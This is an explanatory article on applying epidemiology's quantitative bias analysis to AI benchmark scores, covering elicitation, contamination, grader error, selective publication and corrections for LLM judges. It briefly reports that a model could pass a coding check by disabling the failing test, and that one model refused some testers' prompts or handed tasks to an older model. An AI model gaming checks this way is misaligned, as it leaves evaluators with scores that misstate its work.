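# Quantitative bias analysis for AI capability evaluations

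## What a published score claims and what it leaves unstated

Quantitative bias analysis is a set of methods from epidemiology for recalculating a study's result under stated assumptions about its flaws. A large health study can give a wrong answer if sicker people declined to take part or if a diagnostic test missed cases, and these methods estimate the size of the error. AI capability evaluations, which developers and outside groups use to find out what a model can do, have similar problems. Developers choose which results to publish, test answers leak into training data, graders make mistakes, and some models are tested more carefully than others. Whether these methods can help depends first on what evaluators are claiming when they report a score.

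A model announcement might say, "The model scores 80% on a 500-task benchmark." A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks plus a rule for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers take this combination to represent some wider task or ability. The score means that the model succeeded in 400 of 500 attempts, but most readers also draw conclusions from it about the model's wider ability.

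SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests AI models on 500 software repairs. Anthropic reported a score of 77.2% for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. All 500 repairs come from 12 open-source Python projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the test by the research group Epoch AI. Few people who read the score care about those 12 projects in particular.

### The quantity behind the number

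Someone might want to know how often the model succeeds on exactly these 500 tasks, or how often it would succeed on the larger pool of tasks that resemble them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Two models can differ by a statistically significant margin on the fixed benchmark and show no significant difference on the larger pool. A company deciding whether to buy the model wants to know a third rate, how often the model would succeed on the company's own work.

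In statistics, the estimand is the exact quantity that a result is supposed to estimate. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow a scheme for specifying one from clinical trial guidelines. The evaluator has to state what to measure on each task, which tasks the claim covers (the target population), how to collect the data (including what to do about missing or inconsistent labels), and how to combine the measurements into one figure. For a coding model, a usable estimand might be "the share of bug reports in commercial software that the model fixes in one attempt, after an engineer has given it the best tools and prompts available."

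The last clause of that estimand matters a good deal because a model is always tested inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it through a task. In an earlier post on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic credited outside developers with greatly improving the same model's results by changing only the scaffold. Elicitation, a tester's effort to get a model's best performance, includes scaffold design, prompts, computing budget and extra training.

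Anthropic's footnotes to the 2025 announcement show how much a score can depend on the test setup. The 77.2% came from a simple scaffold with two tools and a prompt to use tools "ideally more than 100 times". A configuration that let the model hold more text in view produced 78.2%. When Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel and had a separate scoring model pick the best candidate, the score was 82.0%. All three are valid scores for the same model on the same 500 tasks, but they measure its performance under different conditions.

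Safeguards can also give the same model different scores. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying weights, yet a table in R&D World (2026) gives Mythos 88.0 and Fable 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another test of practical computer work. Fable scores lower because a safety filter sometimes transfers its task to an older model partway through. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable refused some of the prompts from outside testers or passed them to the older model. The higher score is more useful to a tester who wants to know what the weights can do, and the lower one to a customer.

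### Random error and systematic error

Suppose the 500 tasks are a random draw from a larger pool. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much such scores typically vary. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing this figure next to every score. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives the usual 95% interval, here 76.5% to 83.5%. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error.

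The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Questions that come in related groups provide less information than the same number of independent questions, and Miller found that the proper standard error on one reading-comprehension test was about three times the simple one. The standard error for the 500 repairs, which come from 12 projects, probably needs a similar correction, though its size depends on how similar a model's results are within a project. The error is still random, and more projects would reduce it.

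Systematic error, or bias, is error that does not shrink as testers add questions. Say that leaked answers lift a model's expected score from 77% to 80%. The leak affects a test of 10,000 questions as much as a test of 500, provided it reaches the same share of them. Some arithmetic shows what happens to the interval:

| Tasks | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around a score of 80% | Chance that such an interval contains the true 77% |
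|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 | 76.5% to 83.5% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 78.2% to 81.8% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 79.2% to 80.8% | under 1% |

The larger test gives a tighter interval around the wrong number.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Ordinary 95% intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew. The error there came from the choice of prompt and of LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers). Leniency varies randomly across judges chosen by chance, but a score that depends on a single judge has that judge's leniency in every item, so for that score it acts as a bias. In two of Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. *Ask Which, Not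 How Good* (2026) also found that intervals that do not account for the judge are 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow. Averaging over several judges reduces this problem but does not correct a mistake that all the judges share.

Many announcements omit even random error. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, observe that most evaluation reports give a single number with no measure of uncertainty. Their example is a safety rule that sets the threshold for concern at 25% correct on some test, which leaves an evaluator with no principled way to treat 24.9% differently from 25.1%. When announcements do include error bars, the bars normally cover random error but not bias. A three-point bias would matter a great deal for a model near that threshold, and the standard error would not reflect it.

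### Four parts of the gap

The distance between a reported score and its estimand can be written as a sum:

*reported score − estimand = effort + task choice + grading and leakage + publication + random error*

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, use a similar sum of a true score, several systematic shifts and some noise to argue that a score means little without a theory of what it measures. As a hypothetical example, suppose the estimand is the one above for bug reports in commercial software, and its true value is 70%. A developer runs the model on four public coding benchmarks, all so large that random error hardly matters.

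**Effort.** The developer uses a bare scaffold in which the model cannot run its own code. With that scaffold, the success rate on the target population of tasks would be 64%, a loss of 6 points. Weak elicitation usually lowers a score, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, warns evaluators about this. Elicitation can also raise a score too far. If the estimand concerns ordinary use, a score is too high when it comes from many parallel attempts or from prompts tuned on the scored questions.

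**Task choice.** The benchmarks contain only bugs with a clear description and an automatic check for the fix. These are easier than the average commercial bug, which raises the rate by 8 points, to 72%. When the claim is about everyday work, task choice probably inflates scores more often than not, because problems that a program can grade tend to be well defined. Builders who deliberately collect questions that current models get wrong make scores too low instead.

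**Grading and leakage.** Some of the fixes were in the model's training data. Such leakage of test questions or answers is called contamination, and it nearly always raises a score. On its own, the model would fail 28 of every 100 tasks, but it solves a quarter of those by remembering the fix, which adds 7 points. The checking program then rejects 4 correct fixes per 100 tasks, so the recorded average is 75%, 3 points above the 72% the model would solve on its own. Grading errors can lower a score, if the check is too strict, or raise it, if the check has loopholes. For example, a model might pass by disabling the test it was failing.

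The four benchmark scores are 71%, 73%, 76% and 80%, which average 75%. The developer announces the 80%, which is 5 points above the average. Selective publication like this almost always biases the published score upward, because a developer has little reason to announce its worst result.

The total is 70 − 6 + 8 + 3 + 5 = 80. The score is ten points too high, and people outside the company see only the 80. If the developer had announced the 71% instead, the errors would nearly have cancelled and the score would have been about right by accident.

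The sum is exact because each part is the change from one step to the next, but the size of a part depends on the order of the steps. A leak that turns a quarter of failures into passes adds 7 points to the score of a model that fails 28 tasks in 100, and 9 points to the score of one that fails 36. Parts estimated separately will therefore probably not add up exactly to the total.

Epidemiologists would class publication and task choice as selection bias, because the results or tasks that readers see depend on how well the model did or would do. Grading errors are measurement bias, because they record failures as successes or the reverse. Leakage is also measurement bias if a remembered answer counts as a failure that the grader mistook for a success. Effort fits neither category well, because a tester who uses the wrong scaffold has accurately measured a different quantity. In each case,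 the strength of the bias can be expressed as a number, called a bias parameter, which a published score does not reveal. One example is the quarter of failures that the leak turns into recorded successes.

### Unverified and unverifiable assumptions

A reader would need all of these numbers to get from the 80% back to the 70%, and could find some of them. If the developer releases the model's answers, anyone can regrade a few hundred by hand and count the checking program's mistakes. A subsample like this, in which someone has established the truth separately, is called validation data. Until someone does the regrading, the assumption that the program grades correctly is unverified but checkable.

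An assumption is unverifiable when the published data could not contradict it even if it were false. If a developer obtained four scores and published only one, 80%, a reader might assume that the other three were about as good. That would be true if the four scores were 79%, 80%, 80% and 81%, but false if they were 71%, 73%, 76% and 80%. The announcement would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of it could tell them apart. Reporting the score to more decimal places or adding tasks to the benchmark would not help.

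The standard error itself depends on an assumption of this sort. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" pool. Benchmark builders rarely choose questions at random, and one cannot tell from 500 scores on the test alone whether the tasks outside it are harder. Jo and Wilson raise the same difficulty about wording. A benchmark usually has one phrasing of each question, so a score of 80% fits equally well with an ability of 80% and neutral phrasing, or an ability of 70% and phrasing that adds ten points. They point out that their equations don't determine ability unless one assumes that the effects of phrasing average out to zero.

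Some modelling assumptions are easier to check. The statistical models that NIST recommends require extra assumptions about the benchmark data, but they also give evaluators some ways to check those assumptions.

Whether an assumption can be verified also depends on who is checking it and what data they have. The developer knows its other three scores. A tester with access to the model can rephrase the questions or try a better scaffold. Anyone can check the grading assumption unless the developer keeps the model's answers private, in which case no outsider can. The hard cases are those where a reader has to make a decision now, using only the published figures.

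Researchers have proposed four responses. The first is to correct the score using error rates estimated from validation data. The second is to bound it, reporting only the lowest and highest values that the data allow without assumptions about the unseen part. The third is to state a tipping point, the strength of bias that would overturn the conclusion. The fourth is for evaluators to redesign the test and disclose more about it, so that readers have to make fewer assumptions.

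## How epidemiologists adjust a result for suspected bias

Epidemiologists have long had to correct results for errors that nobody recorded, and the arithmetic is easiest to follow on a health study. In *Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis*, Greenland (2014) uses a study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of a baby. Researchers asked 775 mothers whose babies had died of SIDS (the cases) and 797 mothers of other babies (the controls) whether they had taken antibiotics during pregnancy.

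| | Reported antibiotics | Reported none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 173 | 602 | 775 |
| Controls | 134 | 663 | 797 |

The researchers chose how many cases to include, so this table doesn't show how common SIDS is among babies exposed to antibiotics. Readers can still compare how common exposure was in each group. The odds of exposure are the number of exposed people divided by the number of unexposed people, or 173/602 = 0.287 for the cases and 134/663 = 0.202 for the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.42. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and for a rare disease the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.11 to 1.83, so at face value antibiotics seem to raise the risk of SIDS.

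That interval covers only random error, and the result may also be biased. Some mothers may have misremembered whether they took antibiotics (misclassification, a form of measurement bias). The mothers who took part may differ from those who did not (selection bias). The infection that led a mother to take antibiotics may also have harmed the baby, which would make it a confounder, a third factor that distorts the comparison.

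### Undoing misclassification

Let $A$ be the true number of exposed mothers in a group of $N$. Two kinds of mother report antibiotic use: those who took antibiotics and remember it, and those who took none but think they did. If $T_+$ is the true-positive rate of the mothers' reports and $T_-$ is the true-negative rate, the number $a$ who report antibiotics should be about

$$a = T_+ A + (1 - T_-)(N - A).$$

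Solving for $A$ gives the corrected count:

$$A = \frac{a - (1 - T_-)N}{T_+ + T_- - 1}.$$

Suppose that mothers in both groups report real use 80% of the time and correctly report non-use 90% of the time. The corrected number of exposed cases is (173 − 0.1 × 775)/0.7 = 136.4. The same sum for the controls gives 77.6, and the odds ratio rises to 1.98. Other assumptions give very different answers:

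| Assumed accuracy of the mothers' reports | Exposed cases | Exposed controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 173 | 134 | 1.42 |
| 80% true positives and 90% true negatives in both groups | 136.4 | 77.6 | 1.98 |
| Cases 90% and 85%, controls 80% and 90% | 75.7 | 77.6 | 1.00 |
| 80% and 80% in both groups | 30.0 | −42.3 | impossible |

Epidemiologists call an error non-differential when the error rates are the same in both groups. On average, it moves the odds ratio for a yes-or-no exposure towards 1, according to *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). Correcting for the error therefore usually makes the association stronger, as in the second row.

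Error rates that differ between the groups can bias the result in either direction. In the third row, mothers whose babies died remember real use better than other mothers but also report more use that never happened, and the association disappears. This assumption is plausible because, as Greenland points out, a baby's death may trigger both true and false memories.

The four sets of assumptions all start from the same table of reports, which gives no reason to prefer an odds ratio of 1.98 to one of 1.00. The table does set loose limits on the bias parameters, which rule out the assumptions in the last row. If 20% of unexposed controls had falsely reported antibiotic use, there would be more reports than the 134 that the researchers counted. Chance aside, any true-negative rate below about 83% among the controls would also produce too many reports.

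### Undoing selection

Selection needs a different correction because the missing people never entered the table. Say that an exposed case has probability $s_{11}$ of ending up in the study, an exposed control $s_{10}$, an unexposed case $s_{01}$ and an unexposed control $s_{00}$. Each observed count is the true count multiplied by its probability, and the odds ratio becomes

$$OR_{\text{observed}} = OR_{\text{true}} \times \frac{s_{11}\,s_{00}}{s_{10}\,s_{01}}.$$

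To undo the bias, the analyst divides the observed odds ratio by that fraction, called the selection bias factor. The analyst can often adjust for confounding in the same way, using a factor that depends on how strongly the confounder is related to the exposure and to the disease.

A low participation rate does not bias the odds ratio unless participation depends on exposure and outcome together. Mayeda (2021) demonstrates this in a set of teaching slides, *Quantitative Bias Analysis*, with records of 9,959 people in which the odds of dying were 5.3 times as high for people with high blood pressure. A sample containing half of the survivors and a fifth of the dead, regardless of blood pressure, still gives an odds ratio of 5.3. If the sample instead contains 80% of the survivors with high blood pressure and 10% of the dead with high blood pressure, while the rates for people without it stay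 the same, the bias factor is (0.1 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.31 and the odds ratio falls to 1.66.

Nobody has the full records in a real study, so the probabilities must come from another source. Mayeda gives the example of 5,667 patients with heart failure. The heavier patients had 0.79 times the odds of dying that thinner patients had, as though excess weight protected them. This result may come from studying only people with heart failure. Excess weight can cause heart failure, so thinner patients may more often have developed it from some other illness that also shortens life.

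Mayeda estimated the selection probabilities from the proportions of people in a national US health survey who had heart failure. Heart failure affected 34 of 258 heavier people who died, 29 of 256 lighter people who died, 68 of 3,270 heavier survivors and 23 of 3,096 lighter survivors. These proportions give a bias factor of 0.42 and a corrected odds ratio of 1.88, so excess weight now looks harmful.

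Dividing the original confidence limits by the same factor gives an interval of 1.69 to 2.11. This is too narrow because it ignores sampling error in the four proportions, one of which is based on only 23 people. Allowing for that error widens the interval to roughly 0.96 to 3.7, and this wider interval still assumes the survey resembles the population the patients came from. The correction casts serious doubt on the protective effect, but it is much weaker evidence that excess weight is harmful.

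### From single values to distributions

An analyst who is unsure of a bias parameter can try several values and tabulate the results. Mayeda does this for the blood pressure sample, treating the selection process as unknown. Selection bias factors from 0.4 to 1.6 change the observed odds ratio of 1.66 to values from 4.15 down to 1.04. The true factor was 0.31, so no value in the table reaches the true odds ratio of 5.3. An analyst with only the sample could not have known that the range of factors was too narrow.

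A grid also doesn't show which entries are more likely. Probabilistic bias analysis therefore gives each bias parameter a probability distribution. Suppose an analyst of the SIDS study thinks there is a 95% chance that confounding multiplied the odds ratio by a factor between 0.80 and 1.33. Greenland argues that widening the confidence interval by both extremes, which gives 0.83 to 2.29, overstates the uncertainty, because a large bias and a large random error in the same direction rarely occur together.

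The better calculation uses logarithms, so that the bias can be subtracted and the two variances added. The log of 1.422 is 0.352, and the average log bias is 0.031. The variance is 0.0164 from random error and 0.0168 from uncertainty about the bias. The adjusted interval is then

$$\exp\left(0.321 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.0164 + 0.0168}\right) \approx 0.96 \text{ to } 1.97.$$

This shortcut rarely works for misclassification, because the size of that bias depends on how common the true exposure is. Analysts simulate instead:

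1. Choose a distribution for each true-positive and true-negative rate.
2. Draw one value from each distribution.
3. Correct the table with those values and compute the odds ratio.
4. Discard the draw if any corrected count is negative.
5. Add random error, for example by shifting the log odds ratio by a random amount based on its standard error.
6. Repeat thousands of times, then report the median and the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

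Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, dislike the uniform distribution, which makes every value in a range equally likely. If the range for a true-positive rate starts at 0.6, a uniform distribution implies that 0.599 is impossible but 0.601 is just as likely as 0.8, which hardly anyone believes.

They also warn against drawing the rates for cases and controls independently. Both groups answered the same questions, so if one group's reports are accurate, the other's probably are too. Independent draws would produce too many combinations in which the groups differ sharply, and the third row of the SIDS table shows how much a modest difference can change the result.

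Lash and colleagues see little harm in discarding impossible draws if there are few of them, and ask analysts to report how many they discard. A large number suggests that the assumed rates or the data are wrong. Greenland takes a stricter view, arguing that if the chosen distributions give impossible combinations more than a negligible probability, the interval will not match that of a full Bayesian analysis, whether or not the analyst discards those draws. A full Bayesian analysis updates the distributions in light of the data.

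For the SIDS study, Greenland avoids the problem by drawing different parameters: the chances that a mother's report is correct, given what she reported. One of them is the share of controls reporting no antibiotics who had in fact taken some, with a middle value of 10% and 95% limits of 5% and 20%. No value of these parameters can produce a negative count. After 250,000 repetitions, the median odds ratio was 1.2 and the 95% interval ran from 0.37 to 3.4. The original interval was narrower, 1.1 to 1.8, because that analysis treated every mother's report as correct. Greenland concludes that the data add little to what the analyst assumed at the outset.

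The obvious complaint is that the analyst has to make up the distributions. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias*, a reanalysis of a trial of osteoarthritis screening, calls its own probabilistic analysis "largely subjective". Greenland accepts that the choices are partly arbitrary but argues that the alternatives are no better. The limits of a grid are also arbitrary, and a reader who treats an ordinary confidence interval as the range in which the truth probably lies implicitly assigns 100% probability to there being no bias. This argument shows that an unadjusted interval is not neutral, but it does not show that any particular set of distributions is right.

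### Several biases at once

Most studies have more than one bias, and the order in which analysts correct them affects the answer. Lash and colleagues advise correcting biases in the reverse of the order in which they arose. Usually confounding arises first, because it exists in the population before anyone runs a study. Selection bias arises next, when researchers select people, and measurement error arises last, when they measure them. Because measurement errors affect only the people already in the study, the analyst first removes those errors from the study's counts, then corrects for selection, and finally corrects for confounding.

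The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) published a worked example in *Statistical Methods in Cancer Research Volume V* (2024), based on an Iranian study of opium use and bladder cancer. In the study, 58 of 175 patients had used opium, compared with 27 of 175 controls, giving an odds ratio of 2.72. The researchers had matched controls to patients by sex, so 87% of the controls were men. In a national survey, 24.1% of Iranian men and 2.2% of Iranian women reported drug use, so the control group contained too many opium users.

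IARC's *Incorporating bias assessments into evidence synthesis*, the annex containing the calculation, estimates that opium users among the potential controls had a 93% chance of selection and non-users a 52% chance. Another study had checked Iranian hospital patients' own reports of opioid use, mostly against urine tests, and supplied a true-positive rate of 77.5% and a true-negative rate of 92.1%. The corrections then ran as follows:

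| Correction, applied in turn | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 2.72 |
| Selection of controls | 4.87 |
| Misreported opium use | 28.2 |
| Confounding by sex | 18.6 |
| Confounding by smoking | 8.6 |

Here the selection correction comes before the misreporting correction, the reverse of the usual order, because selection depended on sex and not directly on true opium use. The selection probabilities also came from a survey of reported drug use, so they apply to reported use. If opium use itself had affected who became a control, for example by putting people in hospital, the misreporting correction would have had to come first. With the same parameters, that order would have given 8.4 after the first two corrections instead of 28.2, so an analyst who gets the order wrong can be off by a factor of three even if the parameters are correct.

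There is another reason to doubt the 28.2, which IARC calls close to implausible. After the selection correction there are 29 opium users among the controls, and the assumed false-report rate implies that about 24 of their reports were false. The corrected count is about six people, so a small change in that rate changes the odds ratio greatly. When IARC tried other assumptions, the final odds ratio ranged from 1.28, if only the cancer patients made false reports, to 15.4, if recruiting controls in a hospital had caused additional selection bias. A separate worst-case calculation put the lowest odds ratio consistent with its parameters at 0.58. The best guess of 8.6 is therefore a poor estimate of the size of the effect, and is more useful as a sign that the biases may have hidden part of the association instead of creating it.

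The last step of the table shows a weakness of correcting one bias at a time. IARC divided by 2.17 to remove confounding by smoking. It had computed that factor from the uncorrected counts, and it acknowledges that the factor would change once the other biases were corrected. A simultaneous multiple-bias model describes selection, measurement and confounding together and draws all the parameters in each round of the simulation. It can therefore allow one bias to depend on another, and its interval reflects uncertainty about all of them. Hughes, Carlin and colleagues (2025) work on this kind of analysis.

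This approach requires many parameters, and most of them need a source. *Application of Probabilistic Multiple-Bias Analyses to a Cohort- and a Case-Control Study*, which examined whether the flu vaccine Pandemrix was linked to the sleep disorder narcolepsy, shows how analysts find them. In one of the studies, 59 people with narcolepsy took part, a participation rate of 71%, so about 24 did not. Of those who took part, 59% were vaccinated. The analysts assumed that the vaccination rate among the other 24 was between 30% and 59%, and most likely 45%. If it was 45%, about 76% of vaccinated patients and 65% of unvaccinated patients took part.

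The analysts also had to account for patients whom doctors had not yet diagnosed. They assumed a correlation of 0.95 between the chances of diagnosis for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, reasoning that whatever delays diagnosis in one group probably delays it in the other. They had no participation rate for the controls.

### When to do it, and how

Lash and colleagues say the need for a bias analysis depends on what the researchers want to conclude. A report that only describes its data does not need one, and neither does a study whose ordinary confidence interval is already so wide that the result is inconclusive. An analysis is advisable when researchers draw conclusions about causes, and essential when they recommend action and a plausible bias could change the decision.

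Their example is the research on power lines and childhood leukaemia. By the early 2000s more than a dozen studies had found relative risks of around 1.7, and pooling them gave an interval of 1.3 to 2.3. Some groups called for costly measures such as moving power lines. A probabilistic bias analysis then produced intervals that easily included no effect, as well as effects too large to fit recorded leukaemia rates. Pooling had reduced the random error but not any bias the studies shared, so the evidence was weaker than it looked.

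Much of the remaining advice is meant to keep analysts from favoring a particular result. Analysts should choose which biases to model by their likely size, not their direction, because looking only for biases that weaken a result will skew the analysis. They should report every analysis they ran, explain where each parameter value came from, and repeat the work with different distributions. They should not claim that the analysis proves a bias does or does not explain the result.

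Lash and colleagues prefer to take parameter values from validation data from the study itself. They would spend a substantial part of a study's budget on collecting this data, even if that makes the main sample smaller. Validation data can be biased too, because people who agree to an extra blood test or a diary probably differ from those who refuse. Expert opinion is a worse source because experts tend to be overconfident and to overrate studies that agree with them, so the guidance is for analysts to read the literature themselves.

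Mayeda advises a bias analysis only when a study has a limited number of biases and the analyst can realistically estimate them. With many biases, the total error may be too large to quantify, and the data may be more useful for generating ideas. But Lash and colleagues say that a decision may require a model of many biases at once. Both positions are reasonable. A decision-maker cannot always wait for a less biased study, but Mayeda's conditions are a fair test of whether to put much trust in the results.

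Few epidemiologists follow any of this advice. *Bias Analysis Gone Bad* (Lash, Ahern and colleagues, 2021) observes that few research reports include numerical estimates of bias, although the methods, tools and guidance exist. Lack of software is a less plausible explanation than it once was. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) reviews the programs for measurement error alone, and there are enough of them to justify a review. Other obstacles are the statistical skill some methods demand, the difficulty of justifying parameter values, and the need for data on individual participants.

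Outsiders seldom have data on individuals, so the methods that need only published totals matter most to them. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative bias analysis methods for summary level epidemiologic data*, searched the literature and found 57 such methods:

| Bias addressed | Methods |
|---|---|
| Confounding | 29 |
| Misclassification | 20 |
| Selection | 5 |
| Several biases at once | 3 |

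Of the 57 methods, 38 produce a corrected estimate. Another 18 are tipping-point methods, which calculate how strong a bias would have to be to explain away the result. Only 3 of the 57 are probabilistic methods for a single bias.

The small number for selection is consistent with how little epidemiologists write about it. IARC notes that most published cancer studies include little or no discussion of selection bias. In *It's not all about residual confounding*, Fox, Adrien and colleagues (2024) complain that teaching and methods research in their field focus so much on confounding that it may appear to be the biggest problem. Selection is also hard to study because the people who would reveal its effect are not in the data.

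### Misuse and its remedies

The SIDS table shows how easily someone could abuse these methods. An analyst could make antibiotics look dangerous by assuming equal error rates and reporting 1.98, or make them look safe by assuming different rates for the two groups and reporting 1.00, and could call either result "bias-adjusted".

*Bias Analysis Gone Bad* examines three flawed published bias analyses, one each for confounding, selection and measurement error. The problems were fairly basic: the researchers had not clearly set out the model linking the bias to the result, had given no sample calculation or computer code, had chosen parameter values poorly, and had made little effort to find out how uncertain the correction was. Lash and colleagues think most misuse is unintentional.

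The proposed remedy is mostly following the 2014 guidance and using bias analysis more often, so that reviewers and readers learn what to expect. A sample calculation lets a reader check the method by hand, and publishing the code lets others find errors in the code. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* covers how to list the assumptions behind the original analysis and work out which are likely to fail, an earlier step on which analysts have had little guidance.

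Greenland would go further and give readers a spreadsheet or program in which they can enter their own distributions. They would not need the underlying records, so this need not threaten confidentiality. The tool would not settle a disagreement about the parameters, but both sides could use it to see how much of their disagreement about the result comes from the parameters.

### Translating the method to AI evaluation

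A single benchmark score is like a prevalence, the share of people who have a condition. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes a probabilistic bias analysis for estimating the true prevalence among patients when diagnostic codes are imperfect. A gap between two models is like an effect estimate such as an odds ratio, with the model as the exposure and success on a task as the disease.

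For a single score, the selection formula has only two probabilities: the chance that a task the model can solve enters the benchmark, and the chance that a task it cannot solve does. A score of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If tasks the model can solve were twice as likely to enter the benchmark as those it cannot, the odds in the target population would be 2 to 1, and the true success rate would be 67%. The factor of two is hard to verify, because Mayeda could consult a national health survey, but no such survey exists for the full set of tasks that a claim about a model covers.

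| Element in epidemiology | For a single score | For a gap between two models | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the study | One attempt at a task | One attempt by either model | Well, though related tasks are not independent |
| Quantity of interest | Success rate, like a prevalence | Difference or odds ratio, like an effect estimate | Well |
| Value meaning "no effect" | No clear counterpart; at most a threshold set for a decision | A gap of zero | Well for a gap only |
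| True-positive and true-negative rates | The grader's rates | The grader's rates for each model, which may differ | Well |
| Validation data | Answers that someone has carefully regraded | Regraded answers from both models | Well, if the developer releases the answers |
| Selection probabilities | Two: for tasks the model can and cannot solve | Four: for each model's successes and failures | The formula does; the numbers are hard to find |
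| Survey of the source population | No clear counterpart | No clear counterpart | Poorly, because nobody has a list of the target population of tasks |
| Confounder | No clear counterpart | Unequal elicitation, such as a better scaffold for one model | Partly; task difficulty cannot confound if both models attempt the same tasks |
| False-positive report | A success that depended on a leaked answer | More leakage for one model than for the other | Partly; regrading cannot detect it, because the answer is correct |
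| Strength or dose of the exposure | Amount of elicitation | Amount of elicitation for each model | Poorly; a different amount changes the estimand |
| Publication of some studies and not others | A developer's choice of which scores to announce | A developer's choice of which comparisons to announce | Poorly; correcting one table cannot recover results that nobody published |

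## The case for correcting scores with measured error rates

The argument for correction is that a developer who can measure a bias with validation data should publish the corrected score. LLM judges are the clearest application in AI, because a judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply and a person can regrade a few hundred of them to measure the judge's error rates. Publishing only the raw score treats the bias as zero, which is the objection Greenland raised to unadjusted intervals.

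### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The standard formula comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It is the misclassification correction from the SIDS example, with rates in place of counts:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{apparent rate} + T_- - 1}{T_+ + T_- - 1}.$$

Here $T_+$, the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $T_-$, the true-negative rate, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose a judge accepts half of a model's answers and has a true-positive rate of 0.9. The corrected score then depends on the true-negative rate:

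| True-negative rate | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 / 0.8 | 50% |

In the last row the judge wrongly rejects as many answers as it wrongly accepts, so the raw score happens to be right.

Raw scores can be wrong in either direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider the judge in the top row, which accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw scores are too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it. It also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points looks like 6.

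### How many human labels it takes

The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the error rates are estimates from a finite sample. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend allows for this. Let $p$ be the apparent rate on $n$ judged answers and $\theta$ the corrected rate, and suppose people have labelled $m_0$ wrong answers and $m_1$ correct ones. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

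$$SE = \frac{1}{T_+ + T_- - 1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{T_-(1-T_-)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{T_+(1-T_+)}{m_1}}.$$

Suppose the judge in the top row has graded 500 answers, and people have labelled 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones to estimate its error rates. The ordinary 95% interval around the raw score of 50% runs from 46% to 54%, while the interval around the corrected score of 33% runs from roughly 20% to 46%.

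Running the judge on more answers helps only a little. Even with unlimited answers, the corrected interval would be about 21 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points would take nearly 900 human labels. Lee and colleagues give a figure of about 200 labels for an interval under 10 points, but in their example an apparent score of 30% corrects to exactly zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it cannot extend below zero.

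They also have a rule for dividing up the labels. The evaluator labels a small pilot set, perhaps ten answers of each kind, and then puts more of the labeling budget toward estimating whichever error rate contributes more to the uncertainty. In the example above, the evaluator would label about 127 wrong answers and 73 correct ones. That narrows the interval modestly, from 21 points to about 19.

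An evaluator with 200 human labels could ignore the judge and report how many of 200 randomly chosen answers people marked correct. At a true rate of 33%, the confidence interval would be only 13 points wide. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers is worth using only if its accuracy is above about 85%. Even at 90% accuracy, it helps only when the true score is between about 17% and 83%.

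None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test for judges, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. The correction did remove bias on the Arena data. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time for each of six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

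### Prediction-powered estimators

Prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels without estimating the judge's two error rates. For example, if the judge accepts 50% of all answers, but accepts 49% of a random hand-labelled sample in which people accept 32%, the evaluator subtracts the 17-point difference from 50% and reports 33%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average in the sample and adds an adjustment based on the judge's verdicts on the other answers, weighted according to how informative those verdicts are.

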